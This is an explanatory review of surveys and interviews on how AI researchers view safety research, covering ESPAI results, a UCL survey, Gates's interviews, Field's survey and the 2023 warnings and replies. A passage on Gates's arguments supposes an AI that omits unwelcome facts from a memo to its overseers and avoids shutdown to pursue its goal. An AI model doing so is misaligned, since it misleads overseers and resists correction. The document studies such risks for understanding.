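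Zhang and colleagues changed the definition after consulting safety researchers. They described safety research as making AI systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend, and their examples left out existential risk and policy. They also let people answer "I don't know". Robustness is easier to favour than research on human extinction, and Zhang and colleagues warned that the new definition might account for some of the increase since 2016.

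In 2022 AI Impacts went back to the 2016 definition and found support one point higher than in 2019. The change in wording therefore can't explain the 20-point rise between 2016 and 2022, though how much of that rise had happened by 2019 remains unclear. Chance can't explain the rise either. Even if only half of the respondents saw the question in 2016 and 2022, sampling error would rarely produce a gap of more than nine points.

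Researchers seem to understand "safety" broadly. When Zhang and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with safety research, 15 per cent said they were very familiar, a rating for which the survey gave the example of having worked on the topic. Full-time safety researchers were a far smaller share of the field, so many of these respondents probably had work on robustness or interpretability in mind.

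### The rise came before ChatGPT

Grace (2022) reported the increase in support from 49% to 69% in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, published on 4 August 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the best-known warnings followed in 2023, so the alarm of 2023 did not cause the increase.

The first wave of warnings may have increased support for safety research, but only slowly. Only half of the researchers surveyed in 2016, towards the end of that wave, wanted more of it. Nobody had asked the question before 2014, so we don't know whether support had already risen by 2016. Support rose later, in years that included the first technical agenda for safety, rapid progress in language models and a protest by some 3,000 Google employees against military AI. The surveys don't show which of these, if any, contributed to the increase.

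A growing sense that powerful AI was close doesn't explain well when support for safety research rose. Grace and colleagues combined respondents' forecasts to find the year by which machines had an even chance of being able to outperform humans at every task. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast moved only from 2061 to 2060, while support rose by 20 points. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast moved 13 years closer, to 2047, and support rose by one point.

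The full set of answers from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* shows where the change occurred.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% | 22% |
| More | 35% | 35% | 36% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% | 34% |

Between 2016 and 2022, the share answering "much more" rose by about 19 points and the share answering "about the same" fell by 18, while the share answering "more" hardly changed. Strong support clearly became much more common, but people may not have jumped straight from "about the same" to "much more", since many could have moved up by one step.

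The share of researchers who wanted less safety research fell from 11% to 8%, which suggests that the warnings of 2023 did not turn them against it. Opinion did not split into two camps either. On a scale from −2 ("much less") to 2 ("much more"), the average answer was 0.45 in 2016, 0.89 in 2022 and 0.94 in 2023. The standard deviation, which measures the spread of answers around the average, was about 1.0 each time. The question was only about research, so researchers could still have come to dislike the people giving the warnings.

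The margin of error on the change from 2022 to 2023 is at least four points, so the flat result is consistent with a real fall of three points or a real rise of five.

The surveys also asked about priority relative to the "current" level, so answers could change even if researchers' views on the right amount of safety research did not. A researcher who thinks 5% of AI research should concern safety will ask for much more if she believes the actual share is 1%. If she later believes it has reached 5%, she will answer "about the same". Safety research grew between 2016 and 2022, so the rise in support may understate how much more of it researchers had come to want. Likewise, if respondents in October 2023 thought that governments and companies had begun to take safety more seriously, support could have stayed at 70% even though researchers wanted more safety research than before. Alarm could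 also raise support without changing how much safety research people want, by making them notice how little there was.

### Six venues instead of two

In 2023 AI Impacts added authors from three more conferences and a journal to its survey. If the added authors cared less about safety than NeurIPS and ICML authors, their answers could have hidden an effect of the 2023 warnings. For example, if half of the respondents came only from the new venues and 65% of them wanted more safety research, support among the others would have to be 75% to produce the overall 70%. That 75% would be a rise of six points since 2022.

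Grace and colleagues compared NeurIPS and ICML authors with the full sample on some questions and found very similar opinions, but they don't say whether they checked the safety question. A ten-point gap on this question alone would be somewhat surprising, so the change of venues probably didn't hide a large rise, but it could have hidden a small one.

The definition of safety research is less of a concern, since adding "reducing bias" to the examples made no significant difference to the answers in 2023. Either most researchers already counted such work as safety or they didn't pay much attention to the examples.

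Another set of ESPAI questions concerns only the alignment problem, as Russell describes it. Respondents judged how important it was and how valuable it was to work on at the time, compared with other problems in AI.

| Opinion of the problem Russell describes | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least moderately important | About two thirds | 82% | 86% |
| Among the most important in the field | Not given | 21% | 13% |
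| At least as valuable to work on today as other problems | About a third | 60% | 70% |
| More valuable to work on today than other problems | Not given | 27% | 31% |

The third row, on the value of doing the work now, is the closest ESPAI comes to measuring willingness. The figure doubled between 2016 and 2023 and, unlike support for safety research in general, rose by ten points between 2022 and 2023. This is some evidence that the events of 2023 made alignment seem more reasonable to work on. But the share who considered the problem among the most important in the field fell by eight points over the same period. The new venues may have brought in respondents with more moderate opinions, which would help explain both changes.

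Researchers' estimates of the danger didn't rise with public alarm. In all three ESPAI rounds, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of machines surpassing humans would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean rose from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022, then fell back to 9% in 2023. In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts also asked two questions more directly about extinction, and the results were almost the same in both years.

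### Changed minds or new people

Support for safety research can rise without anyone changing their mind. For example, a field might have 1,000 researchers, 49% of whom want more safety research. If 2,000 newcomers join, 79% of whom want more, support rises to 69% (490 + 1,580 = 2,070 of 3,000 researchers).

The group of authors AI Impacts drew on for its surveys grew roughly fivefold between 2016 and 2022. In 2016 it contacted 1,634 authors, aiming to reach everyone who had published at the two conferences the year before. In 2022 it contacted about 4,271, from a random half of the authors. Even if every author from the first survey had still been publishing there, they would have made up less than a fifth of the full 2022 group. Total support could therefore have reached 69% without anyone changing their mind, if about 74% of newcomers were supportive. In 2023 the median respondent had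 worked in their area of AI for just five years.

Still, newcomers could explain the whole change only if they differed from veterans by about 25 points, and the two groups differed much less on a related question. In 2023, according to AI Impacts, 57.8% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The figure was 58.5% among those who had begun their doctorates by 2013 and 48% among those with at least 20 years in their field. Opinions about risk aren't the same as opinions about research priorities, but such small gaps make it likely that some established researchers also changed their minds.

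The best test would be to ask the same people again. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave them questions they had answered before, to form a "matched panel". It describes the design but gives no results from it.

The distinction matters for judging the effect of public alarm because it changes who was persuaded and when. If veterans changed their minds, they were persuaded as working researchers, but if newcomers account for the rise, they may have been persuaded before they published their first paper, perhaps as students during the first wave.

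### The University College London survey

A larger survey seems at first to contradict ESPAI. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London invited 99,516 researchers who had written AI papers on the preprint site arXiv to take part. They published their analysis in March 2026. Their sample was wider than ESPAI's and included social scientists who study AI and people who apply it in other sciences.

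About 87% of the researchers surveyed thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or that the two were in balance, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the corresponding figures were 57% and 28%.

The team asked researchers an open question about their greatest worry, then read 3,718 written answers and sorted them into categories, placing some in more than one. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk (3.4%) came up less often than hype (5.1%) and the public's poor understanding of AI (5.4%).

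The 3.4% depends partly on how the team divided answers into categories. It separately counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). One answer in the safety category said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, was approaching and "we are not ready". Together, the five categories cover at most 12% of answers, because some answers may appear in more than one. At 12%, worries about powerful AI would be about as common as worries about malicious use. But merging other related categories would also raise their totals. For example, nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

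Researchers were already complaining about public misunderstanding in the 2016 ESPAI, in which 74 people described what they thought the public got most wrong. By AI Impacts' count, 13 said people underestimated how far away human-level AI was, and 11 said people wrongly expected AI to control or fight us. Seven blamed fiction and five blamed poor reporting. More respondents complained about exaggerated ideas of what AI could do than about the press.

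In the London sample, researchers' main worries varied with their views on AGI. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, about half of the sample, 5% named existential risk or alignment and 2% named hype. Among those who disagreed, 1% named existential risk or alignment and 10% named hype. Researchers who doubt that AGI is coming will naturally find warnings about it overblown, so a headline that interests their colleagues could annoy them.

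### How 3% and 70% can both be true

A researcher might think that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and is almost certain to flood the internet with false news. She may well name false news as her greatest worry, but both risks give her reason to say that society should do more research to reduce AI's risks. If every researcher answered this way, existential risk would get 0% in the London survey and safety research would get 100% support in ESPAI.

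In the 2023 ESPAI survey by Grace and colleagues, more than half of the respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. But when asked about 11 troubling scenarios, respondents were most often substantially or extremely concerned about the spread of false information (86%), followed by manipulation of public opinion (79%). Disinformation also came first when the London team asked researchers to pick AI's negative effects from a list.

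ESPAI's definition also covers research on many of the worries that Londoners' respondents named. For example, someone who fears that nobody can explain a model's decisions has a reason to want more interpretability research, ESPAI's first example.

Researchers can be optimistic about AI and still want more safety research. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Bao, Calice and Brossard, who grouped 2,352 AI scientists by their views of risk and benefit. The largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 475 AAAI members, in which 77% prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

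So the 3% doesn't measure how many researchers take existential risk seriously, and O'Donovan and colleagues' question doesn't support their conclusion that only 3% of AI researchers "prioritise existential risks". Safety advocates would make the opposite mistake if they cited the 70% as evidence that most researchers fear extinction, since that figure doesn't even measure how many want research on existential risk.

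### Objections to the surveys

O'Donovan and colleagues think the framing of ESPAI undermines its value. In their view, AI Impacts treated researchers as people with special access to the future, and asking for the probability of extinction left no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The forecasts do depend heavily on how questions are worded. In 2023, respondents asked for the year by which machines would have an even chance of surpassing humans put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for particular years gave answers that implied 34 years. To address this, AI Impacts gives different versions of a question to random groups, reports the differences and averages the results.

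This objection applies less to the safety question, which asks for an opinion rather than a forecast. But that question doesn't mention any tradeoffs, and it is easy to want more of something when nobody has to give anything up for it. In 2016 it also came late in the survey, after questions that mentioned human extinction, which may have made respondents more cautious. Both problems could inflate the level of support, but they are less likely to explain a 20-point rise between two almost identical surveys.

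The London survey let respondents name only one worry, so it would understate concern about any danger they thought serious but unlikely. The team also had to interpret the answers, and one researcher drew up the first set of categories after reading a tenth of them.

Critics can also ask who ran and funded the surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Open Philanthropy, which had helped pay for the first safety grants in 2015, funded the 2023 ESPAI and part of the 2019 survey. AI Impacts preregistered its 2023 analysis and published the anonymised answers, so outsiders can check the calculations, but a funder's interests could still influence which questions a team asks. The London team also began with doubts, in its case about the attention that safety research gives to speculative, long-term risks, and it concluded by urging policymakers to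 concentrate on present ones.

An organiser's name may also affect who replies. In a forum discussion, *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), Markus Anderljung, who had worked on the 2019 survey, suggested comparing the known characteristics of people who did and didn't respond. Zach Stein-Perlman, who helped analyse the 2022 data, answered that there was still no good way to measure any bias from the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on existential risk from AI, and Anderljung agreed.

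AI Impacts checked whether respondents differed from the other researchers it contacted in 2016 and 2023. In 2016, respondents had fewer citations than non-respondents and had spent less time in the field, an average of 8.6 years compared with 11.1. In 2023, people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in industry were 61% as likely. AI Impacts says that highly cited researchers gave much the same answers about extreme risks as everyone else. Grace and colleagues also argue that enthusiasts can't have dominated the sample, because only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. This is only partly reassuring, because the figure excludes respondents who chose the next answer down, "a lot" of thought.

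If the true level of support in 2023 was 50%, supporters of safety research must have been 2.3 times as likely to respond to the survey as everyone else. If support didn't rise between 2016 and 2022, their relative likelihood of responding must have grown 2.3-fold over that period. ESPAI became better known in those years and may have attracted more people who cared about the subject, but a shift that large seems unlikely.

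The London survey is more vulnerable to this problem. Its stated response rate of 7.6% matches the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 (5.3% of those invited) finished it, and the team analysed the answers of 4,260 (4.3%). The survey offered no payment, whereas AI Impacts paid $50 in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative, but they report no comparison with the people who didn't respond. Even so, if people whose main worry was existential risk had been half as likely to respond as others, their true share would be only about 7%.

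Zhang and colleagues asked researchers who opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons what they would do if their own organisation took it up. Three quarters said they would avoid the project, and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. These answers are only intentions, and they concern weapons rather than safety research. But they are closer to behaviour than opinions about what society should prioritise, because they commit respondents to more.

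## From agreeing that safety matters to working on it

About seven in ten respondents to ESPAI in 2022 and 2023 wanted more priority for safety research, but very few worked on it full time. Part of that gap is unsurprising, since most people who favour more cancer research don't plan to do it themselves. The reason for the rest affects how much public alarm could help, because alarm mainly changes awareness and opinion. If researchers stay out of safety because they have never heard the case for it, or don't believe it, alarm could bring some of them in. If they already half agree but have no suitable project, more alarm probably won't help much.

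In a few small studies, investigators talked with researchers or gave them something to read. The results suggest that some people stay out of safety work because they aren't convinced by the argument for it, but that most researchers who accept the argument still don't intend to do the work.

### Putting the case to 97 researchers

In February and March 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of the field. Ninety-two had submitted papers to the 2021 NeurIPS or ICML conferences, and Gates found the other five through recommendations. About two thirds worked in universities, doctoral students were the largest group, and 90% were men. Gates drew lessons from the results in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (2023).

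The conversations lasted 40 to 60 minutes. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which covers 11 of the conversations, Gates emailed the interviewees without prior contact and paid them for their time. In the email, Gates asked about AI's benefits and risks but did not mention AI safety, so it shouldn't have attracted mainly people who already cared about the subject. But few people replied, and Gates thought this had biased the sample towards friendly people.

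Both arguments Gates put to researchers concerned an imaginary AI that runs a company. In the first, which illustrates the alignment problem, the owner tells the AI to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Researchers don't know how to express such wishes fully in mathematics, so a very capable system could do harm by pursuing something slightly different.

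In the second argument, the AI's plans fail whenever people shut it down. It also needs their approval, which they give after reading a one-page memo, so it does better at its task if the memo omits anything that might make them refuse. Nobody has to design the AI to want to survive, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Gates called these pressures instrumental incentives, and they are the reason for predicting instrumental convergence.

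Fifty-five interviewees called the first argument valid at some point, and 55 called the second valid. But 58 called the first argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 people must have called it both valid and invalid within an hour. The interviews are therefore a better record of how researchers reason about the subject than of their settled opinions.

Many of those who objected to the first argument thought developers would solve the problem as a normal part of building AI, or that testing would catch failures before release. Others said that people have badly aligned goals too, that nobody would design the objective so carelessly, or that AI could be safe enough without perfect alignment. The most common replies to the second argument were that designers would choose a better objective or that people would supervise the system. LeCun had raised similar objections a few years earlier.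 Seventeen people considered deliberate misuse the bigger problem, and about a fifth of all interviewees thought humanity would never build such general systems.

### Tools and agents

Field's 2025 survey measured how common some of these objections were. Field had a language model extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, then turned the most frequent ones into nine statements that respondents could accept or reject.

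The answers tended to form two clusters, which Field calls seeing AI as a "controllable tool" and as an "uncontrollable agent". People with the first outlook thought that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off and that others overstated catastrophic risks. They also wanted AGI sooner. People with the second outlook expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and gave safety research higher priority.

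For five of the statements, the table gives the share of all respondents who agreed and each group's average answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement, in brief | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off a misbehaving AI | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
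| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The two outlooks are patterns of correlation, many of them modest, and most respondents probably didn't fit wholly into either. Since 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people overstated those risks, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, because a risk can be overstated and still be serious enough to warrant researchers' concern.

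The groups disagreed more about whether an off switch would deal with self-preservation than about whether self-preservation would emerge. Safety researchers were far more doubtful of the off switch than any other group.

Hostility to safety research doesn't seem to explain why so few people do it. Only 17% of Field's respondents agreed that such research often slows progress and wastes time, and people in industry rejected the idea more firmly than safety researchers did. But the sample included at most about ten safety researchers and 18 people from industry, so that difference could easily be chance. Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates that 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

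### Knowledge and concern

Field suspects that scepticism about AI risk comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. (Field's abstract says that 21% had heard of it, but the detailed results show that more had.) The better respondents knew the idea, the less they tended to think people overstated catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23). Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

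A correlation of −0.23 is weak, since familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. The safety researchers in the sample could have produced much of it. They rated the claim that risks are overstated about 1.7 points lower than everyone else did. If they also scored two points higher on the five-point familiarity scale, which seems likely for people who work on the subject, a rough calculation suggests that their presence alone would create a correlation of nearly −0.2. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect that people who do safety research know its vocabulary.

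Knowing about AI safety may make researchers more concerned, or concern may lead them to read about it. A third factor could also cause both, such as working in a subfield where the problem comes up naturally. Among Gates's interviewees, those who worked on reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding them, were more likely to know the term "AI alignment" and also tended to find the arguments convincing.

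The interviews are a partial test of whether ignorance is the main cause of doubt, because Gates explained the arguments to everyone. Of the interviewees who had never heard of AI alignment, 30 accepted the alignment argument, or roughly half, compared with about six in ten of those who already knew the term. Prior knowledge made some difference, but the difference should have been larger if ignorance were the main cause.

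Field's survey randomly assigned participants one of four passages to read, which could have shown directly whether information raises concern. Opinions moved slightly towards more concern afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result makes it unlikely that a few minutes of reading, about what a newspaper article takes, transforms researchers' opinions.

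### What researchers liked to read

The style of a warning may matter as well as its content. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Collin Burns (2022) asked roughly 28 randomly chosen authors from leading machine-learning conferences to work through the same eight introductions to AI safety, some of them recorded talks, which took about three and a half hours in total. Participants rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

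Jacob Steinhardt's essays on thinking about future AI systems came first overall. They compare an engineering approach, which begins with problems in existing systems, with a philosophical one, which reasons about the limits of very advanced systems. Gates's talk on what AI researchers believe and Sam Bowman's essay urging NLP researchers to engage with safety came next. Pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell were in the middle. Paul Christiano's overview of alignment research followed, then Ajeya Cotra's explanation of why alignment could be hard with deep learning. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last.

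Gates and Burns published this order and the raw data but gave few averages in their summary. A commenter calculated that Steinhardt's essays averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates's talk averaged 5.4, a difference that would occur by chance about 29% of the time. The gap between the top and the bottom of the list is more reliable than the exact order.

The participants' written comments were consistent with the ratings. Participants wanted to hear from AI researchers and see evidence from experiments, and they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field. This fits Baum's warning that some messages alienate the researchers they are meant to persuade.

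The pattern has exceptions. Christiano's overview, one of the more technical pieces, came sixth, while a talk about opinions by Gates, who is not an AI researcher, came second. The participants could see who had written each piece, so they may have favored a familiar kind of author. They also all went through the pieces in the same order, with Carlsmith's argument straight after Steinhardt's popular essays and Gates's talk near the end.

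Popularity with researchers is also an imperfect measure of success. Another commenter pointed out that the two least popular pieces were probably the most direct about existential risk. A gentler essay might win more readers but lead them to work on problems barely related to the danger its author fears. Nobody in the study reported whether the readings had changed their estimate of the risk or their plans.

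Both studies included Russell's essay, *Of Myths and Moonshine*. Field's respondents rated an excerpt from it as the most plausible of the four passages, above a vivid forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. One reader complained that an assigned passage had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". But Field found no significant difference in how much the passages changed opinions. On this thin evidence, alarming writing irritates some researchers, but a calmer style isn't much more persuasive.

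### Guessing what colleagues think

A researcher who is convinced that AI safety matters may still keep quiet because she thinks her colleagues aren't convinced. In a hypothetical department of 100 people, 58 privately think advanced AI is an important concern, but each of them believes only 20 others agree. All 58 avoid the subject at lunch and in grant proposals. Their silence reinforces the impression that hardly anybody cares, and a new student learns to keep quiet too. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and public alarm could end it quickly by giving people an excuse to say what they think.

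The 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues is a good test because it asked respondents to guess their peers' views. Some guesses were far off. Respondents most overestimated faith in scaling, guessing that 47% of their peers had it when only 17% did. They also guessed that 53% wanted more use of insights from neighbouring sciences, when 82% did.

On AGI, however, NLP researchers as a group judged accurately in mid-2022 how many of their colleagues took the subject seriously. Fifty-eight per cent agreed that understanding its development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and the average guess at that share was within two percentage points. Michael and colleagues concluded that the community knew the issue was controversial.

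The average guess can be accurate even when many individual guesses are wrong. On whether governments should regulate NLP, the average guess was close to the true figure of 41%, but 31% of respondents guessed that fewer than a fifth of their peers would agree. Some researchers may have felt similarly alone in caring about AGI. The sample also leaned heavily towards people who follow NLP on Twitter, where arguments about AGI were hard to miss, and other researchers may have judged their peers' views less accurately.

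The AGI question also isn't quite the right one, because a person could call AGI a priority for its benefits, and the survey did not ask how colleagues would regard someone who switched to safety research. Separately, 36% of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed objected only to the comparison with nuclear war and would have accepted a milder version.

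Gates's interviews contain a hint that misjudgement may still exist. Of the 41 people who answered a question about how they would change their colleagues' views of AI, 18 said colleagues should care more about ethics or safety. Some of the colleagues they had in mind presumably share that wish, since it is so common. But 13 said AI was overhyped, so the same departments may also contain plenty of real scepticism.

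Safety researchers can also misjudge one another's views. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally did not see alignment and capabilities research as mutually exclusive, but wrongly predicted that their community would. A capabilities researcher who shares this mistaken belief might expect a colder welcome than she would get.

Correct beliefs about peers can also discourage researchers. Suppose a conference sends a paper on the risks of AGI to three reviewers, chosen at random from a field in which 58% consider the subject a priority. The chance that all three do is 0.58³, or about 20%, so about 80% of the time at least one reviewer will not consider it a priority. A doctoral student who needs two accepted papers to graduate could know the survey results and still choose a topic that reviewers are less likely to question.

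### Agreement without willingness

Gates also asked some interviewees whether they would work on alignment research. Three already did, 13 were interested but had conditions, and 35 said no or that they worked only on nearer-term safety. For 50 people, there is also a clear record of whether they accepted the alignment argument.

| Alignment argument | Not interested | Interested, with conditions | Already working on it |
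|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (37 people) | 25 | 9 | 3 |
| Did not accept (13 people) | 9 | 4 | 0 |

About a third of each group was interested or already involved. Gates had expected the question to measure sympathy for the arguments but concluded that it didn't do this well.

Agreement probably matters somewhat more than the table suggests. Gates tended not to ask the question of interviewees who rejected the arguments or thought AGI impossible, to spare them frustration, so the 13 sceptics in the table were probably unusually open-minded. If everyone who gave no clear answer would have said no, the share interested or involved would be 22% among those who accepted the argument and 10% among the others. On either calculation, a large majority of those who accepted the argument did not plan to act on it.

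Gates sent follow-up emails to 86 of the interviewees in late July 2022, and 82 replied. Forty-two said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Twelve, or 15%, said it caused them to take some new action at work.

None of the 12 had said in the interview that they were interested in alignment research. Of the people who had said no, 7 of 28 later reported a new action, compared with none of the 11 interested people who answered the follow-up. If interest were unrelated to action, the interested group would still report no actions about 8% of the time, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, the result does not support the idea that stated interest predicts action.

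The follow-up question did not ask what the new action was. It could have been a change of research project or a conversation with a colleague, so the 15% should not be read as the share who entered safety research. There was also no comparison group of researchers who had not been interviewed, and some people may have answered favorably because they liked the interviewer.

Even so, these conversations were a strong form of persuasion by the standards of public debate, and much stronger than a headline. Each researcher got up to an hour with someone who knew the subject and could answer objections. Unlike a private conversation, though, a wave of alarm reaches a researcher's colleagues, students and funders at the same time, and it may change what they reward.

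### Problems, publications and pay

Almost all of the 13 interested people said they would need to learn more first, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Gates thinks many interviewees understood the question to be whether they had enough freedom to add a project, rather than whether they would change careers. The project would be related to their existing research and fit their own idea of alignment, which for some meant ethics.

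Those who said no gave similar reasons. They had other priorities and skills, wanted to see the problem in current systems before working on it, or felt too far from the frontier of AI to contribute. Many also assumed that companies, governments or somebody else was already dealing with it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had proposed projects for such researchers in 2016, so six years later either these researchers had not heard of the projects or the projects did not suit them. A computer vision specialist who agrees with a warning still has to find a question she can answer with her own data and methods.

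In a survey by Michael and colleagues, 82% of respondents wanted more interdisciplinary work. The researchers wondered why there was so little of it, and suggested that few people might know how to get useful results that way. The same could be true of safety. But respondents had also underestimated how many of their peers wanted interdisciplinary work, so the survey doesn't show which obstacle mattered more.

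Publication norms may keep researchers working on familiar topics even when they have doubts about them. Eighty-nine per cent of the NLP respondents described their jobs as publication-oriented, including 62% of those in industry. Eighty-eight per cent thought the field focused too much on improving scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, and 67% thought most published NLP research was of dubious scientific value. If researchers keep producing work that they collectively doubt, their agreement in a survey that safety matters will probably not lead the field to reorganise itself around safety.

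Among Gates's interviewees, neither age nor h-index, a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often it is cited, made much difference to interest in alignment work. This is slight evidence against career pressure being the main obstacle, because if it were, established researchers should be more willing than students, since a rejected paper harms them less. But with about 50 answers, only a large difference would have shown up, and established researchers have their own reasons not to switch topics, such as grants for other work and students halfway through their theses.

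The evidence on pay is weaker still, since none of these studies isolated it. Academics in Gates's sample were somewhat more interested in alignment research than people in industry. This could reflect the higher salaries companies pay for other work or, equally, academics' greater freedom to choose their topics. Pay should matter little to a professor who adds one alignment project to her laboratory, but a good deal to an engineer who would have to leave a company to do safety work at a nonprofit. A funded place on a training programme might help the engineer more than another warning.

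## The warnings of 2023 and the split between AI ethics and AI safety

Gates could make the case for safety to only one researcher at a time, but in the spring of 2023 three warnings reached almost the whole field within about ten weeks. Some of the angriest replies came from people who study AI's present harms.

The first warning came in late March, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The open letter that the institute organised in 2015 never used the word "risk", but the 2023 letter asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". It also called for AI research to concentrate on making existing systems safer, easier to interpret and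 better aligned, and for public funding of technical safety research. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Bengio and Musk, and the total eventually passed 31,000.

On 1 May the press reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reports that he worried about fake content, lost jobs and "bad actors", and thought companies should not scale AI up further until they knew whether they could control it. He had once expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less. Hinton had not signed the March letter, but his warning mattered because colleagues could not dismiss him as a representative of old-fashioned AI, as Krueger remembered them dismissing Russell. Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun for the research behind deep learning.

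The third warning was a single sentence calling for mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced it on 30 May. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Russell and his textbook's co-author, Peter Norvig. No leader of Meta, LeCun's employer, had signed.

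Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, hoped the statement would change what researchers believed about one another. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* quotes him calling the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders and complaining of a misconception, "even in the AI community", that only a handful of people were worried. The year before, Michael and colleagues had found that NLP researchers guessed their peers' interest in AGI quite accurately. Researchers may therefore have misjudged one another less than Hendrycks thought, though interest in AGI is not the same as fear of extinction.

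### The replies

The signatories of the pause letter supported their claim of "profound risks to society and humanity" with a list of research, beginning with a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", which criticised the race to build ever-larger language models. On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who had written that paper, responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the letter's sensible recommendations. They had proposed some of these themselves, such as watermarks for synthetic media. They also argued that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

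They blamed longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future, and called it a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm. They were most dismayed by how many computing professionals had signed.

Despite their differences, the two groups agreed that AI should be regulated and that technology executives should not decide its future. Gebru and her co-authors added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should not decide it either, and that people already affected by AI, such as gig workers and artists, should have a say.

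Sara Hooker headed Cohere for AI, the nonprofit research arm of the AI company Cohere. The day after the extinction statement, she told VentureBeat that talk of existential risk "displaces visibility and resources" for many researchers who work on the safety of models already in use. She had in mind problems such as factual errors and the difficulty of auditing models. She thought it was good that some people studied long-term risks, but that too many did, given how hard those risks are to estimate.

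Hooker also said that existential risk was a "fringe topic" at a major machine-learning conference in early May, and that the few researchers who discussed it there told her they felt marginalised. If she was right, the pause letter had not made the subject respectable among researchers in its first month. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face, by contrast, told VentureBeat that the flood of attention to extinction put social pressure on researchers who focused on current risks. Both accounts could be right, since extinction may have dominated the newspapers while current risks dominated the conference.

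Thomas Dietterich was "baffled" by the prominent people who had signed. He said most researchers outside deep learning thought that industry and the press were overreacting to the fluency of language models. Dietterich had won one of the Future of Life Institute's first safety grants in 2015, so he clearly did not object to safety research itself.

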